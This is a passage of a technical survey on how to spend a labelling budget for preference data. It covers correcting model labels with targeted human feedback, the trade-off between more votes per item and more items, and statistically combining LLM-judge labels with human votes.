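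Nobody judged the pairs in the last row. The rule assumed that the larger model's answer was better, yet training on these pairs produced the best assistant. A pair can therefore be very useful for training even if its label is predictable, in which case the developer can use it without asking anyone to judge it. The assumption worked badly for reward models, which seem to need more varied comparisons.

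### Discarding the hard pairs

If clear pairs make the best training examples, a developer might drop the close ones. The publishers of the HelpSteer preference datasets similarly removed the items with the most disagreement. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried a broader kind of filtering on five public datasets, using a separate reward model to score both responses in each pair. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs.

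Djuhera and colleagues then built a dataset, UltraMix, from pairs with well-written prompts, useful kinds of task and labels that agreed with the reward model's scores. It was 30% smaller than the best of the original datasets, and models trained on it scored higher on key benchmarks. They found that filtering by the reward model alone was not enough, and that the prompt's quality mattered too. Because they changed several things at once, the result can't show how much harm the close or disputed pairs had done.

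It also provides little evidence about human disagreement. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so there the filter compared one model's judgments with another's. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where questions have one right answer. A model trained only on clear pairs could do well on these benchmarks and still predict a large majority on every item, even when people are split.

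The comparison by Melikidze and colleagues is better controlled, because the datasets were the same size and used the same prompts. Training on pairs that an LLM judge scored far apart produced better assistants and reward models than training on pairs of two strong answers. But a large gap in the judge's scores does not necessarily mean that a large majority of people would prefer the same answer. In Ali and colleagues' experiment with human ratings, keeping only the unanimous responses worked worst, which suggests the opposite, although that filter also left much less data.

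### RLTHF: correcting a model's labels

In active learning, an item that no person labels usually stays out of the training data. A developer can instead have a model label everything and pay people to correct the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a paper from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, report that this matched or beat full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works as follows:

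1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a prompt that describes the task and the qualities of a good response.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the response that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, then sorts the pairs by the result. At the top of the list, the reward model strongly supports GPT-4o's label. At the bottom, it contradicts the label, usually because the label conflicts with a pattern in the others.
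4. The developer flips the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from where the flipping stops.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's labels from the upper part of the list. Doubtful labels stay out of the training set. The process then returns to step 3.

Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on Anthropic's preference data, which has 161,000 pairs, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used a random quarter of each dataset and added human labels for 4% of that quarter in every round. After six rounds on Anthropic's data, people had labelled about 9,700 pairs, or 6% of the whole dataset. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7% of the dataset.

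The final reward model then labelled the full dataset, and Xu and colleagues trained an assistant on those labels. The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained assistant's answers to those the assistant gave before preference training.

| Source of the labels | Anthropic's data | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus as many human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
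| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues took the human labels for this experiment from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and they changed many of them beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in TL;DR. They did this because the datasets contain many annotation errors. Flipping helped on Anthropic's data, where an assistant trained on the modified labels won 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% with the original labels.

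But flipping also removes real differences of opinion. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the recorded vote has a 40% chance of coming from the minority, and a reward model that has learned the majority's taste will flip it. This helps explain how RLTHF could reach about 90% accuracy on a dataset where Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. Real annotators would have given less consistent corrections.

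The experiment therefore can't show that people are most useful on contested items. Each pair had a single recorded vote, so nobody knows how divided people were on the corrected pairs. The design suggests that most of these pairs were mislabelled rather than contested, since people saw pairs on which GPT-4o's label broke a pattern the reward model had found elsewhere. Xu and colleagues expected GPT-4o's labels in the middle of the list to be right only slightly more than half the time, but they didn't send those pairs to people because they thought it would be inefficient.

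The comparison with random human labels also overstates the benefit of choosing the right pairs. The full method repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful ones, but Xu and colleagues describe the baseline only as GPT-4o's labels plus human labels on random pairs, without mentioning either step. Both steps proved essential in a separate test on Anthropic's data with the weaker GPT-4o mini. Five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the two steps, the same number of targeted human labels raised it only to 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%). A fair test of the selection rule would apply both steps to the random labels too.

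### ACT: matching the work to the error rate

RLTHF gives no way to decide in advance how many labels to buy. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the model's error rate as a starting point. In its method, Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT), one model labels everything and a second model, the critic, estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then review the items with the highest estimates. GPT-4o labelled 88.48% of the images in one dataset correctly, so the budget for human review was the other 11.52%, just enough to fix every error if the critic found them all.

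They tested this on six classification tasks, using the known answers in place of human labels. The table shows how far models trained on each set of labels fell short of a model trained only on human labels.

| Task | Share that people review | Shortfall with GPT-4o's labels | Shortfall with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects in photographs | 11.5% | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Items of clothing | 21.8% | 10.2 points | 3.3 points |
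| Models of car | 9.6% | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 9.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 6.9 points | 0.1 points |

The shortfall remains partly because the critic misses some errors and flags some correct labels instead. Suppose a model gets 120 of 1,000 labels wrong and people review the 120 most suspicious. If 84 of those are real errors, the other 36 errors remain. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate on a small human-labelled sample and adding a margin. An extra 10% nearly closed the gap on four of the six tasks and narrowed it on the other two. These results don't include a comparison with the same number of random reviews, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

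Applying this rule to preferences would be a mistake, because a model can disagree with a human vote without being wrong. In the earlier dataset where people split 84 to 16 on every item, the rule would have people review 16% of the items even if the model always picked the majority's choice. The budget should depend on how far the model falls below the best possible score. Estimating that gap takes several votes per item.

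### When the model is confidently wrong

These methods look for signs of uncertainty, and a confident error, like the one about the padded answer, shows none. In RLTHF, such an error can even become part of the training data. If GPT-4o consistently favours longer responses when people don't, a reward model trained on its labels learns to reward length. The reward model then scores the longer responses well above the shorter ones, so those pairs rise to the top of the list used to select the next training set.

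Using a different model as the critic helps only if it makes different errors. In Kohli's experiment, described earlier, about 9% of the answers that all nine judges agreed on were wrong. The ACT results show the same limit, because on most of the six tasks the labels didn't become fully correct until people had reviewed everything.

A *random audit*, in which people vote on a random sample of the items that the selection rule passed over, is much better at revealing that a problem exists than at fixing it. With Kohli's unanimous answers, 30 random checks would have a 94% chance of including at least one wrong answer, but correcting all the wrong answers this way would take about 11 checks per error. Similarly, in RLTHF's random baseline, thousands of human labels on random pairs improved the final assistant only slightly.

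An audit is worth the effort when the errors have a common cause. Kohli's judges often called a statement a contradiction when it wasn't one. A developer who noticed this in a few audited items could search for every label of that kind, rewrite the prompt, or train on votes about similar items. If the errors have nothing in common, only a full review will find them all.

Dissenting votes in an audit need careful reading, because some people will disagree with the model even when it is right about the majority. Suppose one person votes on each of 300 items, and the model predicts that 95% of people will prefer its choice on every item. If it is right on 291 items, but 95% of people prefer the other option on the remaining nine, about 23 people will vote against it, most of them on items it got right. Replacing the model's label after every dissenting vote would therefore add more errors than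 it fixed. Asking a second person about those 23 items would leave about nine on which both people voted against the model, and about eight of those would be real errors. The whole audit would take about 323 votes.

A small audit can still miss a problem confined to one kind of request. If medical questions make up 1% of the data, 300 random checks will include about three of them, so a developer worried about them should sample them separately. In RLTHF's spot check, people look at fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from the part of the list where the reward model's scores agree most strongly with GPT-4o's choices. For Anthropic's data, that is at most about 160 pairs. Xu and colleagues found no serious mismatch with human preferences. A check of that size would reveal a model that applied the wrong criteria throughout, but it could easily miss errors limited to a rare topic.

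Developers should also be careful about how they weight audit votes in training. Lin, Shi and colleagues tested a version of ACT that gave each item a chance of review in proportion to its suspected error, then gave more weight to reviewed items that had been unlikely choices. A reviewed item that had a 0.5% chance of being chosen counted 200 times as much as one certain to be chosen. On the car photographs, the resulting model was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% when people reviewed the most suspicious items. These weights are useful for measuring an error rate, but in training they can let a few audited items outweigh the rest.

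## Is it better to label more items or to collect more votes on each?

The audit described above collected a second vote on only 23 of its 300 items. A developer who can collect 3,000 votes could get one vote on each of 3,000 items or ten votes on each of 300. Spreading the votes across more items is better for ranking two systems, and often for training a model to give the majority's answer. A developer who wants to know which items people disagree about needs many votes on each one.

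### Ranking two systems

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two reward models more often picks the response most people prefer. The usual method is to collect several votes on each test item, merge them into a majority label, and count how often each model matches it. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that the same number of votes gives a more reliable comparison when each vote goes to a different item.

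In this setup, every item has a correct label, and each vote matches it with a probability above one half. The developer has k votes and puts m of them on each item, labeling k / m items. The developer then chooses the model that matches more of the majority labels. The theorem states that, for a large enough budget, the chance of choosing the better model is highest when each item gets one vote (m = 1).

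A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the better model is right more often by a margin ε. If each label is correct with probability q, that model's average lead in the test is (2q − 1)ε, because a wrong label gives the point to the wrong model. Three votes per item raise the accuracy of the label from q to 3q² − 2q³, which multiplies the lead by

(2(3q² − 2q³) − 1) / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q)

This factor is never more than 1.5. If the developer instead uses the votes to label three times as many items, the lead stays the same but the random variation around it shrinks by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so labeling more items is better. For example, with votes that are 70% accurate, three per item give labels that are 78.4% accurate and a lead 1.42 times as large.

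This calculation compares upper limits on the chance of error, so it isn't a proof. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which the chance of error falls as the sample grows. The proof applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings at smaller budgets. One vote per item was best in all of them, and they conjecture that this holds for every budget.

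They list three exceptions:

- The developer needs to know how accurate a model is, as well as which model is better. If votes are 80% accurate and a model is right on 90% of items, it will match only about 74% of single votes.
- New items are expensive.
- Errors in the votes favour the worse model. Hurried annotators might share its bias towards long answers, for example. Merging several votes can then reverse a wrong result.

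The theorem depends on each item having a correct answer that annotators tend to favour. Dorner and Hardt define it as the answer that a majority of the whole annotator population would give, so on an item that splits 55 to 45, they count 45% of the votes as errors. Under this definition, a reward model that predicts 55% scores no higher than one that predicts 99%. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that one label per item is not enough for understanding disagreement, and recommend first collecting several votes on each item in a small sample to find problems with the instructions or the choice of annotators.

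Developers often compare two assistants by their win rate, which doesn't require correct answers. If t is the vote share for the new assistant's response, the win rate is the average of t over all items. With n items and m independent votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(t) + E[t(1 − t)] / m) / n

More votes on the same items reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. If two annotators agree 73% of the time and the win rate is near one half, Var(t) is 0.115 and E[t(1 − t)] is 0.135. For the same total number of votes, collecting five per item gives 2.8 times the variance of collecting one. Two votes per item are better than one if preparing a new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a vote. Preparation is unlikely to cost that much when a model can generate the responses cheaply, but it quite possibly will when specialists have to write the prompts.

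The same argument applies to log loss. A developer can therefore use one vote per item to find out which of two models predicts vote shares better, without knowing the true share on any item.

### Counting people as well as votes

These calculations treat every vote as independent, but annotators usually vote on many items and bring the same tastes to all of them. Suppose 60% of people always prefer warm responses and 40% always prefer blunt ones. A panel of five randomly chosen people will have a majority for blunt responses 32% of the time, and having the same panel label more items doesn't lower that chance.

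Some research on evaluation recommends far more ratings per item than Dorner and Hardt do. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven datasets to simulate comparisons between two models. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make the result more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more items.

That work treated ratings of different items as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead kept track of who gave each rating. They built thousands of artificial datasets by randomly sampling items and raters from real datasets. They also simulated two models. The first drew its answers from the human ratings. The second did the same, then randomly changed a fraction of its answers (30% in the results below).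 A good test should find that the first model matches people better.

Ignoring who gave each rating made the results look more certain than they were. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. The test of accuracy needed 500 ratings to reach statistical significance when the simulation ignored these batches, but 2,500 when it kept them.

The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result with raters tracked, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

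| Data | What the test compared | Total ratings | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Matches with the majority label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Average difference in rating shares | 1,000 | 20 |
| Safety of conversations | Matches with the majority label | 5,000 | 40 |
| Safety of conversations | Average difference in rating shares | 1,000 | 100 |

Only the first of the two rows for majority labels agrees with Dorner and Hardt, but the design of the safety simulation may partly explain the apparent inconsistency. Every sampled person rated every item, so with one rating per item, a single person rated everything. Some of the benefit of 40 ratings per item may therefore come from having 40 people. The simulated models also answered each item once per human rating, so extra ratings came with a better estimate of each model's usual answer, whereas Dorner and Hardt's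 models give one fixed answer per item.

The measure is much of the reason the other two rows need so many ratings. With only one vote on an item, the estimated share can only be 0% or 100%, so the difference between two sets of shares means almost nothing. Log loss avoids this problem because it scores each prediction against individual votes. None of these datasets contains preference labels, but Pandita and colleagues' warning about raters applies to any panel whose members vote repeatedly.

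### Training a model

Older research on training compared paying for a second label on an old example with paying for a first label on a new one. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) added random errors to the labels in 12 standard datasets, then trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. On a mushroom dataset, repeating labels worked better than adding examples when labels were 60% accurate and 100 examples were already labelled, but adding examples worked better when labels were 80% accurate and 50 examples were labelled. Repeating labels had a clearer advantage when examples were expensive. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, five labels per example beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

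Sheng and colleagues also found that sending more votes to the most evenly split items helped at first but eventually did worse than giving every item the same number of votes. The extra votes kept going to a few items whose majority was already almost certainly right, such as one with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other. Items with three matching votes got no more, although 23% of such items have the wrong label when each vote is 60% likely to be correct. A better rule used the Beta distribution to estimate how likely each majority was to be wrong, and combined this with the uncertainty of a model trained on the labels. It raised average accuracy from 73.7% with equal votes to 79.5%.

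Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, identified three conditions that favour repeated labels: a flexible classifier, which can memorise errors; moderately accurate annotators; and a small budget. When labels were 55% accurate, repeating them helped on five of 12 real datasets, and all five had many features. As the budget grew, labelling each item once eventually worked better. In one simulation with 75% accurate labels, the change came at about 60,000 labels. With enough examples, the classifier could learn the pattern despite the errors.

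These results are now mainly of historical interest. Unlike modern language models, the classifiers started with no knowledge of the task, and every simulated label on a dataset was equally likely to be wrong, so no item was more contested than another. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, which found that single labels on more examples work better for language models when the errors are realistic. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports a similar result for search, using labels from a language model. With a fixed number of labels marking relevant passages, one label per query on many queries gave better rankings than two to four per query on fewer queries.

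Label quality can still matter more than quantity when the errors follow a pattern. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with known answers. They could buy correct labels or, for a tenth of the price, labels from a much smaller model. When the budget could buy at most 64 correct labels, buying only the cheaper labels worked best. A mixture worked best when the budget could buy a few hundred correct labels, and buying only correct labels worked best when it could buy more than about 1,000.

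Larger budgets favoured quality here, but they favoured quantity in the 2014 simulations. This is probably because independent human errors average out over many items, while a small model tends to repeat its mistakes and the larger model can learn them.

The evidence from preference data is thinner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. After people and models checked and filtered the data, 290,000 pairs were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which was about nine times as large. So the number of items is a poor guide to a dataset's value. But the curation changed both the labels and the choice of pairs, so the result doesn't show whether a second vote is worth more than a new item.

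MultiPref has four votes per item, so a developer could test this directly by training one reward model on a single vote for every item and another on all four votes for a quarter of the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) supplies only the single-vote half of that comparison, because it keeps one random vote per item to imitate how preference data is usually collected. There is some theoretical reason to expect that labeling more items would work better, since Cheng and colleagues showed that errors from a reward model's simplified formula average out only over new items.

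### Learning how people split

The labels used to train a model to predict vote shares can show those shares only if at least some items have several votes. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how many votes are enough. The experiment used 2,179 training items from ChaosNLI, the language-inference dataset with 100 votes per item. Kohli trained a small language model on soft labels made from random subsets of those votes and tested it on new items.

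One test used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how closely the predicted shares matched the human shares. The other correlated the entropy of the model's predictions with the entropy of the human votes, to check whether the predictions were more spread out on items where people disagreed more. For each number of votes, the table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to all 100 votes the model achieved.

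| Votes per item | Matching the shares | Ranking items by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The match with the vote shares levels off at about ten votes per item, while ranking items by disagreement takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that the match depends mostly on the largest share, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Measuring disagreement also requires the smaller shares. Three votes on a preference item can only split three to zero or two to one. They will be unanimous 28% of the time on an item where voters overall split 60 to 40, and divided 27% of the time where voters split 90 to 10, so three votes often fail to show which of the two items is more disputed.

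A simple prior can replace some of the votes. When Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three possible answers, ten real votes matched the shares almost as well as 100. The prior did not significantly improve the ranking of items by disagreement.

Kohli also tested whether *label smoothing*, which Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tried on photographs, could give a developer the same benefit without extra votes. Label smoothing spreads a fixed part of each majority label's weight evenly over all possible answers.

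Smoothing brought the predicted shares closer to the human ones, by a little over half as much as real votes did. But it didn't help the model find the items that divide people. The correlation was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 at five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 with real votes. Smoothing treats every item as equally doubtful, so it can't teach a model which items are more doubtful than others. The table shows the mismatch with human vote shares on three groups of test items. Lower values are better.

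| Training labels | Least disagreement | Middle | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Moderate smoothing (30%) | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Heavy smoothing (50%) | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Real vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing did best on the items with the most disagreement, but it also made the model's predictions far too uncertain on the clear ones. Real votes also improved predictions for the items with the least disagreement, so a developer who collected several votes only on contested items would miss that improvement.

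These vote counts may not apply to preferences. In a smaller experiment on conversation safety, where people chose between two answers, three votes per item gave 90% of the improvement in matching the vote shares and 62% of the improvement in ranking items, so matching the shares again took fewer votes.

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how to divide a budget between votes and items to train the best model. Going from three votes to 20 on every training item takes about 37,000 more votes. That is enough to collect three votes on each of about 12,000 new items instead.

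### Should every item get the same number of votes?

Wen and colleagues, who linked the value of a vote to the fall in log loss, tested ways of dividing a budget on three datasets of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn. The first two columns of the table show how much each additional vote improved the prediction of another person's vote on the same turn. The last two compare ways of allocating an average of one vote per turn, and negative numbers mean the method did worse. All figures are in bits.

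| Dataset | Gain from the first vote | Gain from the second vote | Gain from spreading votes evenly instead of concentrating them | Further gain from a learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| M3ED | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

The second vote on an item adds less than the first, which favours spreading votes over more items. But the predictions made before the first vote used only how common each emotion was, not what the speaker had said. A developer whose model can already guess the emotion from the text would gain less from the first vote, so labelling a new item could have less of an advantage over collecting a second vote.

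Wen and colleagues compared spreading the votes evenly with putting three votes on some turns and none on the rest. Spreading did better in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and significantly better in 14. The concentrated method allocated votes without regard to what the turns contained, so it is a weak baseline. The score also measured how well the votes predicted people's labels for the next turn of the conversation, so the result may not hold for unrelated preference items.

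An adaptive method gave each vote to the turn where a trained model predicted it would help most, based on information available before anyone labelled the turn. The method beat spreading votes evenly at all five budgets on IEMOCAP and M3ED, but at none on EmoWOZ, where it was significantly worse at one budget. The available information hardly predicted which EmoWOZ turns would benefit from more votes. Wen and colleagues recommend using already labelled items to test whether such information predicts the benefit of more votes before building an adaptive system.

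Simpler rules that favoured turns with uncertain predictions mostly failed. On M3ED, favouring turns where the two most likely emotions were nearly tied increased the loss by 0.10 bits compared with spreading votes evenly. Another vote may not improve an uncertain prediction much, as with the nervous presenter.

### Votes per item for each purpose

The Skywork row is the only one in this table based on preference data.

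| Target | Votes per item | Evidence | Type of data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding which of two models more often picks the majority's choice | One | Dorner and Hardt: proof for large budgets, numerical checks for smaller ones | Theory | The majority's choice is correct, and new items are cheap |
| Estimating one assistant's win rate over another | One | The variance formula above | Theory | New items are cheap, and many different people vote |
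| Comparing models by the difference in rating shares | 20 to 100 | Pandita and colleagues: simulations from real ratings | Toxicity and safety | Models answer each item as often as people rate it |
| Training a simple classifier | One with accurate labels or a large budget; several with noisy labels and a small budget | Sheng and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Standard datasets with simulated errors | Errors are independent, and each item has one correct answer |
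| Training a reward model | Not tested | *Skywork-Reward-V2*: curated pairs worked better than far more uncurated ones | **Preference data** | The gain came from better data, not from other changes in training |
| Predicting vote shares | About 10 | Kohli | Language inference, with a smaller test on safety | The set of items is fixed |
| Ranking items by disagreement | 20 to 50 | Kohli | Language inference, with a smaller test on safety | The set of items is fixed |
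| Predicting people's labels for the next turn of a conversation | An even spread, unless a tested rule does better | Wen and colleagues | Emotion labels | Labels on one turn help to predict the next |

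## How should a labelling budget be divided between people and a model?

A developer who wants a single number, such as a new assistant's win rate over the old one, can have an LLM judge label all the items cheaply and collect human votes on only some of them to estimate how far off the judge's average is. The developer then has to decide how many human votes to buy and for which items.

### Correcting the judge's average

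*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, which takes the average of the model's labels and subtracts the model's average error on items that people have also labelled.

Suppose the judge picks the new assistant on 58% of 10,000 items. On 500 other items, chosen at random, people prefer the new assistant 52% of the time and the judge picks it 57% of the time. The judge's rate is 5 points too high on those 500 items, so we subtract 5 points from 58% to get a corrected win rate of 53%.

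This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the human votes measure the judge's bias directly. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator. If people label n items and the judge alone labels N others, its variance is

Var(human label − judge label) / n + Var(judge label) / N

Judge labels are cheap, so the developer can use a large N, which makes the second term small. The first term depends on how much the judge's errors vary between items. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of the 500 items, the 95% margin of error is 4.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the human votes alone. A much worse judge would widen the margin beyond 4.4 points.

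*PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by giving the judge's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the N items − judge's average on the n items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the best weight for yes-or-no labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.58, which makes the estimate 52.6% and cuts the margin of error to 3.5 points.

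With plenty of judge labels, weighted optimally, n human labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − r²) human labels would give without the judge, where r is the correlation between the human and judge labels. If people and the judge each prefer the new assistant about half the time, r is about 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which they agree.

| Judge agrees with a human vote | Correlation | Each human vote does the work of |
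|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.1 votes |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.3 votes |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 votes |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 votes |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 votes |

At a correlation of 0.7, the figure is 1.8 votes if the judge labels ten extra items for every item people label, and 1.3 votes if it labels one.

Disagreement among people limits the correlation, just as it limits a judge's accuracy. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, even a model that predicted every vote share exactly would have a correlation of only 0.68 with single votes. Each vote combined with the model's predictions would then be worth at most 1.85 votes used alone.

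The correction adjusts only the average and leaves each judge label unchanged, so it can't repair a set of labels for training a reward model.

### A limit of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, under these conditions:

- Both the human score and the judge's score for each answer are either 0 or 1.
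- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The judge's score matches the human score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system earns a score of 1.

The last condition describes a judge that is no better at judging than the evaluated system is at answering. The proof first shows that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate above, so the saving depends on the correlation. It then shows that under the last condition r² can't exceed one half.

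Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's scores match the human ones on 90 answers. If the judge passed every answer, its labels would be useless. If it caught all ten wrong answers but also failed ten correct ones, its labels would be far more informative, but r² would still be only 0.44, so each human label would be as useful as 1.8 human labels without the judge. A judge that failed ten answers at random would, on average, have no bias and agree with people on 82 answers, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

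For win rates, the last condition often fails. When two assistants are evenly matched, the score (here, the win rate) is 50%, and a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time is well above it. The theorem's limit of two then doesn't apply, and a good enough judge could save more. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings from GPT-4's labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, stayed below a factor of two for every system, though they came close for some. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the measured savings are out of date, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

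The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated system, each human label can be worth at most four labels used without the judge. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict also increased the savings on MMLU, but they stayed below a factor of two when the system was better than the judge.

Another way around the limit is to accept some bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's failure rate together with the judge's rates of correct and false alarms. They use the human labels to restrict the judge's rates to a plausible range, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it if the range is wrong. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately had up to about 30% less squared error than the best alternative they tested, with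 the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

### What labels cost

The number of human labels worth buying depends on their price relative to an LLM judge's. Recent prices come mostly from tasks other than preference labelling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the cost of labelling hate speech, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) the cost of labelling opinions in text. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which does include preferences, 51 lawyers scored and compared pieces of legal work. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives the price per call for a cheap and a strong LLM judge.

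| Task | Human price | Model price |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | $0.083 per crowd label | $0.001 with GPT-5.2 |
| Opinions in text | £0.41 for three crowd labels | At most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model; about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Meaning of "they" | $0.41 per crowd label, or $0.93 per usable one; $0.69 for local students | Not given |
| Legal work | About $16 per judgment | Not given |
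| One call to an LLM judge | Not given | $0.0002 for the cheap judge; $0.0016 for the strong one |

The cost of a crowd label more than doubled in the pronoun study because the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers. The legal figure is the estimated value of the lawyers' time, $48,500, divided by 3,069 scores and preferences. The estimate uses rates of $1,000 an hour for some lawyers and $125 for others. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

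Model labels aren't always much cheaper than human labels. In the sentiment study, the estimated cost of labelling an example with GPT-5.2 Pro was about two-thirds that of three crowd labels, because the estimate allowed for around 10,000 tokens per example.

### How often to ask a person

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use these prices to work out how often a developer should pay for the more expensive label. In the simplest version, every item has the same chance of going to a person. Let D be the average squared difference between the human and judge labels, and V the variance of the human labels. The best chance is

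√((judge price / human price) × D / (V − D))

If D is too close to V, the judge isn't worth using and people should label everything.

With evenly matched assistants and a judge that disagrees with people 15% of the time, V is 0.25 and D is 0.15. At $1 per human vote and $0.00156 per judge label, the developer should send about 4.8% of the items to a person. A budget of $1,000 then pays for about 20,000 judge labels and 970 human votes, which together are as precise as about 1,560 human votes alone. Because of the square root, quadrupling the price of a human vote halves the share of items that should get one. At $16 per vote, that share is about 1.2%.

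At the prices for GPT-5.2 Pro and the crowd in the sentiment study, the same error rate would mean having people label 99% of the items. An expensive judge needs a much lower error rate to be worth using.

The chance of asking a person can also vary by item. The best rule makes this chance proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the item, up to a maximum of 1. An item with four times the expected squared error is therefore twice as likely to go to a person, unless the maximum applies. Corrections from items with a smaller chance of selection get more weight to keep the estimate unbiased, as in the weighted version of ACT. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) traces this kind of allocation to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work in statistics and extends it to several judges with known prices and unknown reliability.

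Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rules on Chatbot Arena by estimating GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1. When they set the rules using comparisons between other models, the item-by-item rule needed about 40% of the budget required to reach the same accuracy with the expensive labels alone. On a subset containing only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%.

This test used no human votes. The expensive label was the majority of ten verdicts from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small model trained to predict those verdicts. These two models should agree more often than a model and a person would, so the savings may not carry over to human votes. Another test used human labels of whether an answer was correct and supported by its source. Both rules improved on human labels alone, but choosing items individually was little better than using the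 best fixed rate.

Choosing items individually helps only if the judge's errors are concentrated on items that the developer can identify. These tests measured the cheap model's uncertainty as its predicted share times one minus that share. A version that used the true errors often did much better. Overconfidence is especially harmful because an unexpected error on an item with a 1% chance of selection is weighted by 100 when that item is selected.

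### When a cheaper human judgment is available

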